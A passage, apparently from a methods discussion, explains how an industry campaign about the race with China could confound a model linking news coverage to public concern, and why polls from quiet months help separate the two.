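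An industry campaign about the race with China can also raise coverage in a month when neither government has acted, and the model at the start of this section would attribute the increase to c rather than b. Researchers therefore need polls from quiet months too. If coverage and concern both rise, the index is probably measuring fear, even if the campaign caused it. If coverage rises but concern does not, the campaign has influenced newspapers but not the public.
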